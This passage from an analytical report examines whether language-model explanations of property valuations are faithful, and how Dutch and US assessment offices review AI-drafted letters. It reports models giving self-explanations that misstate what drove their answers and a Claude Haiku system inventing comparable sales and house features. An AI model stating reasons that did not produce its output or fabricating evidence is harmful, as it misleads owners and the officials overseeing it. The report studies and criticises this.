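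Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help an observer, whoever wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Gemini 3 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points across the five model families.

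The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings that an outsider lacks. This seems fair, since the difference was positive in every family. But the substitute explanations still produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was reasoning that a different model could have supplied. That reasoning may well be true of the model in question, because models that learn from similar texts probably decide in similar ways. Still, a good score doesn't by itself show that a model's explanation describes its own process. The comparison with LightGBM has the same weakness, but it is much smaller here because the observers had to predict actual answers.

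In about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers, who read it and then predicted the wrong answer. The rate was about 15 percent for the smallest model and between 6 and 9 percent for the leading ones. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the genders were reversed.

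In most datasets, though, misleading explanations did not come mainly from hidden prejudice. When the question was whether someone earned more than $50,000, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, but changes in sex, race or age did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the features most relevant to the task, which for a valuation would be features like floor area and location.

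### Why both results can hold

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Matton and colleagues found positive average scores for every model they tested, so explanations tended to mention the concepts that affected the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were helpful on average, but they also counted hundreds of highly misleading ones per model.

They also measure different things. Suppose a language model has to say whether homes are worth more than €350,000. Its explanations always cite floor area and never the street name, although the street has the larger effect on its answers. Without the explanations, an observer correctly predicts the model's answer for 80 of 100 altered homes. With them, the observer gets six more right, all of them homes whose floor area was changed. The 14 remaining errors are mostly for homes whose street was changed. The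 explanations score a 30 percent gain on the second study's measure, among the better results, because they correct six of the observer's 20 errors. They do badly on the first study's measure because they never mention the street, the largest influence.

The choice of questions matters too. The first study took its bias questions from a set that other researchers had written to provoke unfaithful explanations, while the second used mostly ordinary records. The gain nearly disappeared on the second study's moral questions. The second study also used models that were a generation newer. Better models may account for part of its more favourable result, but the differences in method are too large to tell how much.

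Mayne and colleagues point out that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where every case has to be right. An owner receives one letter about one home, so a high average score gives them little assurance that their own letter is informative.

### When a conventional model supplies the number

Some systems combine the two approaches. In EXPRESS, a Taiwanese system by Du and colleagues, LightGBM sets the price and a language model compares the home with similar ones. Users can decide what counts as similar, for example by narrowing the range of building ages. Changing these settings could be an easy way to test the explanations. If a home's record is complete, the change produces a different set of similar homes, and so a different explanation, but LightGBM's estimate stays the same.

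The Welsh Government published a test of a more ambitious system in March 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Testing Land Valuation Methodologies* compares five ways of valuing property and land in Wales, using 9,606 sales in nine small areas kept out of the training data. One of the five consists of four copies of a small Claude Haiku model, prompted to act as a chartered valuer, a developer, an environmental economist and a representative of the local community. Each copy receives a few facts about the property and a starting value from a linear regression model. The copy then returns four scores, a value, a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and an explanation, typically of 200 to 400 words.

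In the table, R² is the share of the variation in prices that the estimates account for. An R² of zero means the estimates are no better than giving every home the average price, and a negative R² means they are worse.

| Method | Within 20% of sale price | Average R² in the nine areas |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 43.2% | 28.2% |
| Linear (ridge) regression | 36.2% | 26.1% |
| Language-model system | 28.6% | 15.6% |
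| Nearest comparable sales | 18.4% | −199.7% |
| Replacement-cost formula | 12.1% | −22.7% |

Tesseract Academy considers none of the five accurate enough for taxation. The language-model system started from the regression's value and made it less accurate overall. According to the text, the system was less accurate than the regression in all nine areas, but according to the figures for each area, it was more accurate in one. Agreement among the four copies was a weak guide to accuracy. In the 62 percent of cases where they agreed most closely, only about a third of the values were within 20 percent of the sale price.

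The starting value probably influenced the final value more than anything in the explanations did. About 89 percent of the final values were within 25 percent of the starting value, and 34 percent were within 5 percent. The researchers could have checked this by raising the starting value and rerunning the system, but they don't report doing so.

The way the system combines the four values creates another gap between the stated reasons and what determines the final estimate. Each copy's weight is 10 raised to the power of its confidence rating. If the valuer reports 8 and the other three report 7, the valuer has 77 percent of the weight, but the reader still gets four explanations of similar length.

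Tesseract Academy also found invented evidence in the explanations. The environmental economist cited flood risk and the developer cited oversupply, though neither had data on these. In one example, the system gave a value of £185,000 for a semi-detached house in Roath, Cardiff, that had sold for £295,000. The valuer wrote that comparable properties typically sold for £170,000 to £200,000, but according to the researchers, the system had no access to comparable prices in Roath. The valuer also mentioned a modest garden and 1990s construction, but the researchers' list of inputs includes neither a garden nor a year of construction.

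They don't report how often such inventions occur, so the example shows only that they are possible. They add that false statements of this kind don't directly affect the numbers. If that is right, the comparable sales in the Roath explanation played no part in the value they supposedly supported. Otherwise, the value relied on sales that the system had made up.

Before presenting the results, the researchers list land tax appeals that require a "narrative justification" among the system's suitable uses. After the results, they list taxation among the unsuitable uses and conclude that "explainability without accuracy is worse than no explanation". But accuracy would not have fixed the Roath explanation. Even if the house had sold for exactly £185,000, an owner who wanted to check the value would still have looked for comparable sales that the system had never been given.

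## Experiments on whether citizens and officials notice wrong reasons

A wrong reason in a letter does little harm if the official approving the letter removes it or the owner notices that it is wrong. None of the studies cited here tested whether either happens with property valuation letters. Researchers have shown people explanations of other decisions, such as those about daycare places and loans. Most of these experiments measured whether people trusted the decision or thought it fair, but not whether the explanation led them to the real cause.

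### Reasons make decisions seem fairer

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave 4,250 people in Germany three fictional cases to read. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applied for a master's programme. In half of the groups an official had signed the decision, and in the other half the letter said the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

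The groups also read different reasons. In the daycare case, one version of the letter told the mother only that there was no place for her child. A second added that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which is uninformative because every lawful decision does. A third gave the general rule for allocating places. The last two gave the rule and a reason specific to her case. One explained that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

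The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating across the three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| General rule and specific cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| General rule and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |

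For an official's decision, the empty reference to the regulations had nearly half the positive effect of the specific cause. In the university case, the researchers found no significant difference between the empty reason and the specific ones when an official had signed.

Letters with specific reasons were rated best overall, and specific reasons helped most when the decision was automated. This may favour faithful letters, since they have to be specific, but participants saw only the letter and could not check it against a file. Even if one of the daycare centres did have a free place and a clerk had overlooked the mother's application, the letter could have contained the same sentence about full centres, and participants would have had no reason to rate it differently. The ratings therefore measure the effect of text that sounds specific, which a language model can produce whether or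 not it has the real reasons.

Henning and Langenbach care about perceived fairness partly because people are more willing to comply with procedures they consider fair. That willingness is useful when the assessed value is right, but it could keep the owner from objecting when the value is wrong. The experiment didn't measure willingness to object.

Across the study's three cases, participants rated explanations that gave the specific cause and explanations that said what would have changed the outcome about equally fair, although the specific cause did better in the daycare case. Owners may therefore accept a tax letter that says what the value would be with a different floor area almost as readily as one that gives a specific cause, and the office can verify the stated value by running the valuation model.

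Trust has the same limitation as fairness. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* is based on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first of two representative surveys, 717 people received an explanation of the procedure, of the rationale, of both, or of neither. Every explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second survey, of 1,005 people, examined explanations with specific instructions for getting the result the person wanted. The researchers conclude that explaining a recommendation in any form strengthens trust. If that is right, an office can't use high trust as evidence that its explanations are good, because poor ones would raise it too.

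The effect varies with the kind of decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. Some of the added trust went to the human decision-maker, so a convincing tax letter might also make an owner trust the appraiser more. FORRT's entry of the same name in an atlas of replications lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues with a mixed outcome. Explanations again increased trust, but accessibility also mattered.

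Aoki and colleagues studied whether the type of explanation affects how accurate, fair and trustworthy a government algorithm seems to the people it affects (University of Tokyo, *Profs. Naomi Aoki and Kentaro Maeda's co-authored paper*, 2024). According to the university's summary, some types might work better than others, and the effects might differ between fields. Results for visas and daycare may not carry over to property tax.

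### Convincing stories about the wrong cause

One of the four surveys in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* comes closer to testing whether people notice wrong reasons, because GPT-4 wrote some of its explanations without access to the cause of the errors it was explaining. In this survey, 82 people saw pictures that an image classifier had labelled wrongly. They wrote two lines on what might have gone wrong, then compared their text with one by GPT-4.

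The researchers had tested the classifier by blurring parts of each picture until the label changed. It had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile in one picture, and the label changed when they blurred a cloud. When GPT-4 had this result, it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without the result, it wrote that the tall shape of the lighthouse might look like a missile.

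Participants found GPT-4's text at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 percent of cases when GPT-4 received the result of the blurring test, and in 66.8 percent when it did not. The difference is only 8.6 percentage points, and it is uncertain because the researchers tested each percentage against 50 percent and not against the other. The lighthouse's shape may also have contributed to the classifier's mistake, since the blurring test shows only that the cloud was necessary for it. But participants had little basis for telling which explanation described the classifier and which was a good guess. A tax office creates a similar situation if it gives a language model a home's characteristics and value but no feature contributions.

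The researchers also tested SHAP-based stories about students, football matches and loan applicants. The figure of over 90 percent who found them convincing comes from a survey of 66 laypeople, who each judged two stories. They saw the person's or team's characteristics and the story, but not the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether the story made sense. In the survey, 79.7 percent said the stories made them more confident that they understood the prediction.

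A group of 36 data scientists, who saw the SHAP values, found the stories convincing in 77.8 percent of cases. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues make the related point that nobody can use the SHAP values to check assumptions that the language model has added. The data scientists may have been more critical because they had the numbers or because of their training, but the survey can't show which, since the laypeople had neither.

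One of the example stories the researchers printed says a loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the table above it lists the housing as rented. Readers can spot this error without SHAP values. The researchers call the stories understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, and their comments do not mention the mistake. A real applicant would probably have noticed it, since people know whether they rent. Property owners likewise know whether they have a garage, but not whether the model raised or lowered their valuation because of a nearby railway station, so they could miss a wrong reason of that kind.

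The best evidence for written explanations comes from the fourth survey, in which 68 people acted as bank employees and answered questions about a credit model, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP plot. With a story, 83.8 percent picked the right one-sentence summary of why the applicant got the assessment, compared with 33.8 percent with a plot. When asked how a change in two characteristics was likely to affect the decision, 64.7 percent answered correctly with a story and 48.5 percent with a plot. A third question asked them to pick the statement that matched the story or plot, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

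So people learn more from text than from a chart of contributions, which gives a tax office good reason to prefer a letter to a table. But the survey did not include deliberately false stories, and readers who take in a letter's main point this well will presumably take in a false one too. Even with a story, about a third of participants couldn't say how a change in the characteristics would affect the decision, which is what an owner needs to know before objecting to a recorded floor area.

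### Officials who approve drafts

An official should be better able than an owner to notice a wrong reason, because the office has the valuation model's figures. One data scientist in the survey remarked that checking an explanation against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch. This is the argument for letting a language model draft explanations and an official approve them, but it works only if the official has the figures and takes the time to compare them with the draft.

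In the picture survey, participants took an average of 68 seconds to write their own explanation and 5 seconds to evaluate GPT-4's. They were online workers judging a sentence or two with nothing at stake, so an official responsible for a tax letter should take longer. But the office uses a language model to save time, and careful checking reduces that saving.

The usual worry about such reviews is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. Experiments have not always found it. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) compared people making government decisions with no help, with suggestions from fixed business rules, and with suggestions from machine learning. Some of the suggestions were wrong. The algorithms helped people make more correct decisions overall, and explanations combined with experience helped them detect incorrect suggestions. The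 paper recommends choosing the algorithm carefully and training the people who use it.

Participants in that experiment had to decide whether a suggestion was correct, whereas an official who approves a tax letter has to decide whether its explanation is correct, which takes different knowledge. An experienced appraiser may see at once that €350,000 is a reasonable value for a home but miss that the letter gives the wrong reasons for it.

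Experience could even make a false reason harder to notice. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen describe a police officer whose computer recommends watching one area while the officer thinks others have much more crime. That officer notices the conflict and has to choose, whereas an official who reads a plausible but false reason may never notice a conflict. If the draft lists the nearby station as a reason for a higher value, an appraiser who knows that buyers like good transport links will agree, even if the valuation model lowered the value because of the station.

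In the comparison of five language models, many of the errors matched common assumptions, so an official who shares those assumptions will tend to miss such errors. The official may also "correct" a faithful sentence that sounds odd, such as a statement that a second bathroom lowered the estimate.

An office can't tell from its approval rate whether its reviews work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts give a wrong reason. If officials catch 10 of them and approve the rest, the approval rate is 99 percent. If they catch 40, it is 96 percent. The second review is much better, but the office can't see that because it doesn't know there were 50 errors to find.

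### An experiment with valuation letters

To find out how many errors people catch, researchers have to plant the errors themselves. A test of owners could use a fictional 130-square-metre home. This year, the municipality has wrongly changed the home's recorded floor area to 150 square metres, and the price per square metre has risen from €3,000 to €3,060. The assessed value therefore rises from €390,000 to €459,000. Whichever change is counted first, the wrong floor area accounts for at least €60,000 of the €69,000 rise.

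Each participant would get one of three letters. The first gives the new recorded floor area as the main reason for the rise, and the second gives rising prices in the neighbourhood. The third is a general leaflet with no reasons for this home, included to show whether a misleading reason is worse than none. Everyone could open the same documents, including a floor plan, photographs, the municipality's record and a list of nearby sales, before deciding whether to object and on what grounds.

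The main result would be the share of participants who object to the floor area. The researchers should also ask about trust and fairness, to see whether the letter people like best is the one that helps them find the error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 20 percent at the 5 percent significance level, they would need about 290 people per letter, or 870 in all. Henning and Langenbach's survey had nearly five times as many participants.

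Officials would need a different test. Each could review 40 drafts based on closed cases, so that no real owner receives a wrong letter. Ten drafts would contain a wrong reason, five of which agree with common expectations about house prices and five of which do not. Half of the officials would see the feature contributions next to the draft, and the others only the letter and the property record. The score has to count false alarms as well as errors found:

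score = share of wrong drafts corrected − share of correct drafts wrongly changed

An official who corrects 6 of the 10 wrong drafts and wrongly changes 3 of the 30 correct ones scores 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. An official who changes half of the drafts at random scores about zero, because this catches half of the errors but also alters half of the correct drafts. Small municipalities employ only a few people for this work, so several municipalities would have to take part.

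An office could use the comparison between the two groups to decide what to spend money on. If officials with the contributions find most of the plausible errors and officials without them find almost none, a second reviewer who also lacks the contributions will add little. If both groups miss the errors, providing the contributions is not enough, and the office needs a check that does not depend on an official noticing the error.

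## Language models in assessment offices and the controls around them

Dutch municipalities began using language models to process objections when they received more than their staff could handle. According to NL Times' *AI-generated objections overwhelm Dutch municipalities* (2024), companies that charged owners no fee had automated the filing of objections, and each objection could cost a municipality around €600. Objections reached 685,000 in 2023 and fell to 325,000 in 2024, after a new law made the business less profitable. Daniël Verloop, an AI specialist for the municipality of Montferland, said it and at least nine others had begun using AI to process objections.

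Language models had written some of the objections too. One was about noise and vibration from a nearby mill that had been gone for 50 years. Another was about rising damp, because the software had wrongly placed the home near water. An office that relied only on the text of the first letter when replying could assure the owner that the valuation already accounts for the mill.

### AiBezwaar

The best-documented system is AiBezwaar ("AI objection"), an optional module in objection software from the supplier PinkRoccade. Several municipalities describe it in the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch authorities list the algorithms they use. The Algorithm Register's *AiBezwaar (Taxation)* entry for the municipality of Aa en Hunze, last changed in June 2025, explains how an objection leads to a suggested reply:

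1. PinkRoccade's program sends GPT-4o a copy of the objection, a list of possible grievances, and a request to find details such as the property's WOZ number.
2. GPT-4o finds the details and matches the owner's complaints to grievances on the list.
3. PinkRoccade's program searches a database of earlier answers for the one that fits best.
4. An official sees this answer as a suggestion and can use it, edit it, ask for new suggestions or write something else.
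5. If the official edits the text or writes a new one, it joins the pool of suggestions for later objections.

GPT-4o sorts the complaints here, and the suggested text comes from the pool. GPT-4o therefore has less opportunity to turn a minus sign into a plus sign, as language models did when they wrote explanations from SHAP tables. However, a reason that was right for one home may be reused for another where it is wrong.

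Suppose an official writes in 2025 that "the valuation already includes a deduction for railway noise." This is true, because the valuation model subtracted €6,000 from that home's value. In 2026 the municipality removes distance to the railway from its model. When another owner complains about the trains, GPT-4o identifies the complaint correctly and the program selects the 2025 answer as the best match. Every step has worked as intended, but the letter is false because the model no longer makes that deduction.

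The software cannot detect this from the data listed in the entry, which are the assessment number, the citizen service number, the name and address, the WOZ number, the applicant, any representative, the grievances and the reasons for the objection. The list does not include the valuation model's output, the assessed value, the home's recorded characteristics or the comparable sales. The program can look up missing details in the tax application, but the entry's example is finding a WOZ number from an assessment number and an address.

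Assessment offices wanted standard answers to grievances before they had language models. Waarderingskamer's *Best practices bezwaarafhandeling* (2023) records a request for the council to provide a standard answer to each grievance, because professional representatives often raise the same ones. The council declined because municipalities are responsible for their own answers, but it offered to share blocks of text that municipalities sent in.

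AiBezwaar adds texts to its pool without anyone having to submit them. This can spread good corrections, because when an official fixes the railway sentence, colleagues can use the fixed version. But the entry mentions no check before texts enter the pool and no step for removing them when the valuation model changes, so the old sentence may remain available alongside the new one.

The entry describes two human controls. Officials should always assess the suggested text and draft their own letter, and they must mark the objection as founded or unfounded before they can close the case. As far as the entry shows, the software enforces only the second, so an official could decide the objection correctly and still send a letter that gives a wrong reason.

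### Other municipalities

The Algorithm Register entries for Hollands Kroon (*AiBezwaar (Taxation)*, January 2026) and Heusden (*AiBezwaar*, April 2026) repeat Aa en Hunze's description almost word for word, including GPT-4o and the list of data. Only the Hollands Kroon entry adds a start date, February 2025, and a data protection impact assessment (an analysis of privacy risks). The shared text probably comes from the supplier, so the three entries are closer to one description than to three independent ones.

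Aalten's October 2025 entry in the Algorithm Register, *AiBezwaar (Taxation)*, is shorter and doesn't name the language model. According to the entry, the software processes everything in an objection and connects to the tax system and databases to retrieve relevant data and reduce manual input. That data might include the assessed value or the recorded floor area, but the entry mentions neither.

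Aalten also lists a draft reply among the system's functions, but the technical description covers only how the system sorts grievances. The same description appears in the Algorithm Register's *aIBobjection* entry for Heemskerk (March 2025), where officials write the reply themselves. Both municipalities rely on "human control and continuous model improvement" to limit mistakes in processing and categorising, though a correctly categorised objection can still get an unfaithful answer.

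Rotterdam took a more cautious approach to the text. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart processing of WOZ Objections*, the city used an assistant from NextHuman from March to December 2025 to link passages in an objection to known grievances. The assistant did this with text embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, and used image recognition to link the owner's photographs to the same grievances. An appraiser checked these links, assessed the objection and entered any new value. The program then filled a fixed template with standard texts, and according to the entry, the letter was not written by generative AI.

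Rotterdam has the most extensive human review of the Dutch systems described here. A colleague checks the outcome of every case, the city reviews this checking process each quarter, and staff examine samples afterwards. But the entry also says that in most cases the employee only has to proofread the letter.

### What the Waarderingskamer recommends

The Waarderingskamer, which supervises all these municipalities, published a guide to AI for them in April 2026, *AI handreiking voor de WOZ-uitvoering*. The Waarderingskamer considers AI necessary because of staff shortages and demands for transparency. The guide's example applications draw on conversations with suppliers and users and include both existing practices and future possibilities.

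In one of these applications, a language model sorts and summarises objections and helps draft decisions on them, and an employee checks the text. In another, AI uses the data in the valuation report to generate a personal explanation of what makes up a home's WOZ value.

The valuation report doesn't show how the value was calculated from the reference sales, which is a problem for the personal explanation. If a language model receives three sales, at €320,000, €345,000 and €372,000, and a WOZ value of €350,000, it can describe the homes accurately. But any explanation of how the €350,000 is made up would be a guess, such as that the owner's larger plot accounts for the difference from the cheapest sale. The guide also suggests using a language model to rewrite information in simpler Dutch, which doesn't require the missing calculation, and having an employee check that the message about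 the valuation stays the same.

The Waarderingskamer sets seven conditions for using AI:

- AI supports trained staff and improves the quality of their work.
- The organisation is open about its use of AI and can explain how an application works and what it produces.
- A named person is responsible for each application, and an employee always assesses AI output that the organisation uses in individual decisions with legal consequences.
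- Personal data stay in locations the organisation controls.
- The organisation considers sustainability when it chooses AI.
- It periodically assesses bias and the risk of hallucination, meaning that a language model invents information.
- It periodically evaluates the data, the sources and the reliability of the application.

An office could meet all seven conditions and still send letters with unfaithful reasons. If a letter cites a real station 200 metres from the home, that is not a hallucination, even if the station didn't affect the valuation. The office may also be able to explain how its language model works. The last condition comes closest to addressing the problem, because comparing letters with the valuation model would be one way to evaluate reliability, but the guide doesn't mention that comparison.

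Under its step-by-step plan, however, employees should support AI results as far as possible with recognisable information from other sources, such as market data and sale prices, and need not explain how the AI works technically. They should also present these results as if they came from their own professional judgement.

This advice is reasonable because owners can check a sale price much more easily than hundreds of decision trees, and the Waarderingskamer doesn't want officials to blame the computer. But following it can also hide a mistake that the owner could have corrected. For example, the guide proposes using image recognition to find extensions on aerial photographs. If the program mistakes a party tent for an extension, and the employee who reviews the photograph misses the error, the home's valuation goes up. If an official then defends the new value by citing three nearby sales,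 the owner has no reason to mention the tent, but would probably do so if the official mentioned the photograph.

The advice is also hard to reconcile with another part of the guide, which requires authorities to be able to explain how a decision was made and what role AI played in it.

An appendix includes prompt-writing tips from a government-wide handbook. One is to be careful with leading questions, because a language model is likely to confirm what they suggest. This applies to a prompt such as "Explain to the owner why €375,000 is correct." Another tip is to ask for step-by-step reasoning to make the output easier to explain. This is less useful for a valuation letter, because the language model's reasoning can't show how a separate valuation model reached its estimate. It might show why the language model chose its sentences, though experiments on self-explanations give reason to doubt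 even that.

### A complex model as a second opinion

The Waarderingskamer acknowledges that random forests and boosted trees can value homes accurately, but considers them harder to use because they are difficult to explain. It suggests setting values with a simpler model and using a complex one to help find errors. Cook County does the reverse, setting values with a complex model and using a simpler one to help find errors.

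This arrangement makes it easier to write faithful letters, because the office can read the reasons from the simpler model. Suppose a price-list model values a home at €340,000 and boosted trees value it at €385,000. The appraiser finds that the record lacks a dormer. With the dormer added, the price-list model gives €362,000, and the office can state in the letter that the dormer accounts for the extra €22,000.

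If the appraiser instead raises the value to €370,000 because the second model gave a higher value, the price-list model accounts for only €340,000 of it. The same problem arises with any later manual correction. The second opinion also compares only two values for the same home, so it can reveal a wrong value but not a wrong reason in a letter.

### Which texts an employee has to review

The guide's rules on human review are hard to reconcile. It requires employees to check all AI output when handling objections. But its step-by-step plan lets the review of AI output used in individual decisions depend on the risk and take place at the level of the model, the process or the property. The methods it lists include samples and ratio studies, which compare estimates with sale prices. For the personal explanation of a value, an employee has to step in only when something specific is unclear.

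One way to reconcile these rules is to treat the explanation as information about a decision the municipality has already made. Employees would then review every reply to an objection, check samples of valuations, and look at an explanation only if an owner asks. This is workable, and nobody could review every valuation individually. But explanations would get the least review, even though they are the text most owners would read. Few owners object, but any owner could receive a personal explanation, possibly while still deciding whether to object.

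An unclear explanation is also a poor sign that the reason it gives is wrong. Suppose a municipality generates 12,000 explanations, 600 of which give a wrong reason, and owners ask about 240 of the 12,000. If the wrong explanations are as clear as the correct ones, employees will see about 12 of the 600. They will see fewer if the wrong ones sound more plausible than the correct ones.

A random sample of 240 explanations would also contain about 12 wrong ones, but the office could use it to estimate that about 5 percent of all its explanations are wrong, give or take 3 percentage points, and to look for a common cause. The 240 explanations that owners ask about do not support such an estimate because they are not typical. In either case, employees need the valuation model's output to recognise the wrong reasons.

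### Verifying facts

In May 2026, two Waarderingskamer employees and the head of the company MelonMinds presented the guide to municipalities. In *Webinar*, Kuijper, Hessing and Kerstholt (2026) advised staff to verify the facts in a language model's text, not just proofread it. They repeated in their slides that staff must check all AI output when handling objections, and added that they should verify it through official sources.

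This is better advice than Rotterdam's proofreading, because proofreading can miss a wrong fact in a fluent letter. It works less well for claims about causes, because different statements about the same station require different evidence.

| Statement in the letter | What an official needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Your home is 200 metres from a station | A map |
| Homes near stations in this town sell for more | Sales data |
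| The station raised the value of your home | The valuation model's output for this home |

An official who has confirmed the distance and the sale prices may well consider the whole paragraph verified. The guide's example of an official source is the website of the Dutch courts, where an official can check a cited ruling but not why a model produced €350,000.

Kuijper and colleagues recommended low-risk uses for a first trial, such as simplifying text and resolving error messages from the national WOZ database. They also told municipalities to document what a model does and what data it receives. The register already lists the data that AiBezwaar receives, and the valuation is not included.

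### Assessors in the United States

The assessor's office in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, uses a system called Assessor's Community Educator (A.C.E.). According to IAAO's *Putting the AI in apprAIsal*, a set of slides about the project, the office launched it on 11 January 2024 and hoped it would reduce the number and length of telephone calls. Damian Lara, the county assessor, presented it to lawyers and assessors that December.

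A.C.E. answers questions from the public and helps appraisal staff respond to owners who protest a valuation. *Putting the AI in apprAIsal* (Lara and Rhee, 2024) lists its sources as New Mexico's property tax code, regulations, case law, relevant attorney general opinions, IAAO standards and the office's own policies and procedures. Limiting a language model to these documents makes it less likely to cite a rule from another state. It also makes an answer easier to check, because staff know where to look.

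None of these documents contains the reason a particular house's valuation rose from $310,000 to $345,000. A.C.E. could use the tax code to tell an owner correctly which standard of value the law prescribes, but that answer would be no more specific than the reference to the regulations in the German survey. Staff who want to give a reason specific to the house have to add it from another source.

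Lara and Rhee describe a separate AI system that combines the office's data to value commercial properties, but they do not mention a connection between it and A.C.E. They describe the restricted sources but no procedure for reviewing the responses to protests. The slides mention testing and extensive public feedback in the first month. Members of the public can report unhelpful or rude answers, but they lack the information needed to recognize an unfaithful one.

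The assessor's office in Alameda County, California, has a similar assistant, which it built with Cal Poly DxHub, a university centre. DxHub describes it as a chatbot that gives the public and staff citable answers from California's property tax rules. Readers can use the citations to check statements about the law. The description covers explanations of rules, not of individual valuations.

In *Adjusting the Temperature* (2025), Ted Smith, chief counsel of the Kansas Department of Revenue, told property tax lawyers to verify everything a language model produces and to supervise it as they would a paralegal. He also warned against asking a question that contains its own answer, such as whether a property is surely worth at least $500,000. He wrote that the resulting document "feels convincing but lacks independent verification."

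For standard notices, Smith recommends a low temperature, a setting that makes a language model more consistent. The model gives each possible next word a score z, and the temperature T determines how strongly it prefers the words with the highest scores:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of choosing word i. Suppose a sentence begins "The nearby station" and the model is choosing between "raised", with a score of 2, and "lowered", with a score of 1. It chooses "raised" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99 percent at 0.2.

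A low temperature is sensible when the language model's most likely word is correct. If the model often describes a nearby station as adding value when the valuation model subtracted money for it, a low temperature makes that error occur in nearly every letter. The error is then easier to find, as it would be in a faulty template.

### Claims about automatic evidence

Promoters of AI valuation describe systems that would produce the evidence for a valuation as well as the letter explaining it. In *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* (2025), Will Rinehart writes that AI appraisals can generate "evidence packages" and comparable sales to explain how a system reached a value. He cites two customers of C3 AI. Riverside County, California, signed a five-year contract in 2023 after a pilot in which appraisal became 40 percent faster and four models replaced 30. New York City's finance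 department began a pilot for valuing condominiums.

These examples concern valuation. Rinehart doesn't show a package that either office gave to an owner, or report a test of whether the evidence matched the calculation.

*The 3 p.m. Problem* (2026) appeared in IAAO's magazine through its programme for commercial partners. Will Jarvis, who wrote it, is the chief executive of Valuebase, which sells AI to assessors. The article opens with the owner of a commercial building asking which comparables the office used. Jarvis writes that, with AI, the office could collect the relevant sales from the past 24 months in seconds, adjust their prices and generate an analysis "with documented reasoning." He says staff would spend 30 minutes reviewing the analysis instead of 100 minutes assembling it by hand.

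The owner asked about sales the office had used, but the system's answer would contain sales it had just found. Jarvis reports no test of whether these match the sales and adjustments behind the original value. He wants experienced appraisers to review unusual properties and outliers, but a letter about an ordinary house can also contain a plausible but wrong reason.

### None of the documented controls uses the valuation model

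The table sorts the controls by what they rely on. AiBezwaar's pool of earlier answers counts as a restricted source because it limits where suggested text comes from, although the municipalities don't present it as a safeguard.

| Office or guide | Human review | Restricted sources | Comparison of the reasons with the valuation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aa en Hunze, Hollands Kroon, Heusden, Aalten (AiBezwaar) | Official assesses the text and decides on the objection | Earlier answers | None described |
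| Heemskerk | Officials produce the reply | None described | None described |
| Rotterdam | Appraiser checks each step, colleague checks each outcome, staff check samples | Fixed template | None described |
| Bernalillo County (A.C.E.) | No procedure described | Tax law, standards and office policies | None described |
| Alameda County | None described | Tax rules, with citations | None described |
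| Waarderingskamer guide, objections | Employee checks all AI output | Official sources for verification | None described |
| Waarderingskamer guide, personal explanation | Employee steps in when something is unclear | Data from the valuation report | None described |

None of the controls in the eight offices or the guide compares a letter's reasons with the valuation model. Human review is the most common control.

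Public descriptions may leave out some of what offices do. An appraiser in Rotterdam could have the model's calculation open while reading the letter, and the register entry might not include that. The register is also incomplete. Gemeente Beuningen (2025) noted in July 2025 that taking part was not yet compulsory. That November, Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights organisation, reported that the ten largest Dutch municipalities provided too little information about their algorithms. Eight of them missed the legal deadline for answering its document requests.

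Other offices may therefore have better controls that they haven't published. For AiBezwaar, incomplete reporting is a less likely explanation for the omission. The register has a question about which data the system uses, and three of the four municipalities listed items as minor as the name of the owner's representative. If their software received the feature contributions or even the assessed value, we would expect them to have listed that too.

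## What law and courts require of stated reasons

A law that obliges an authority to give reasons can require adequate reasons, which would justify the decision to anyone who checked them, or actual reasons, which are the ones that produced the decision. An official who decides a case personally and then writes down why will usually meet both standards. A generated letter about a valuation model's estimate can easily give adequate reasons that are not the ones that produced the estimate.

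Suppose a municipality has recorded a home's floor area as 125 square metres, and its valuation model multiplies this by €3,200 to get €400,000. The floor area is actually 115 square metres, for which the model would have produced €368,000. According to the letter sent to the owner, the municipality based the value on three nearby sales, at €392,000, €401,000 and €410,000. An official found these sales after the model had run. The sales are real and the homes sold are similar to the one described in the records, so the sales are adequate reasons for valuing a home of the recorded size at €400,000. But they are not the actual reasons for the valuation, and they give the owner no cause to check the floor area.

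### The duty to state reasons in Europe

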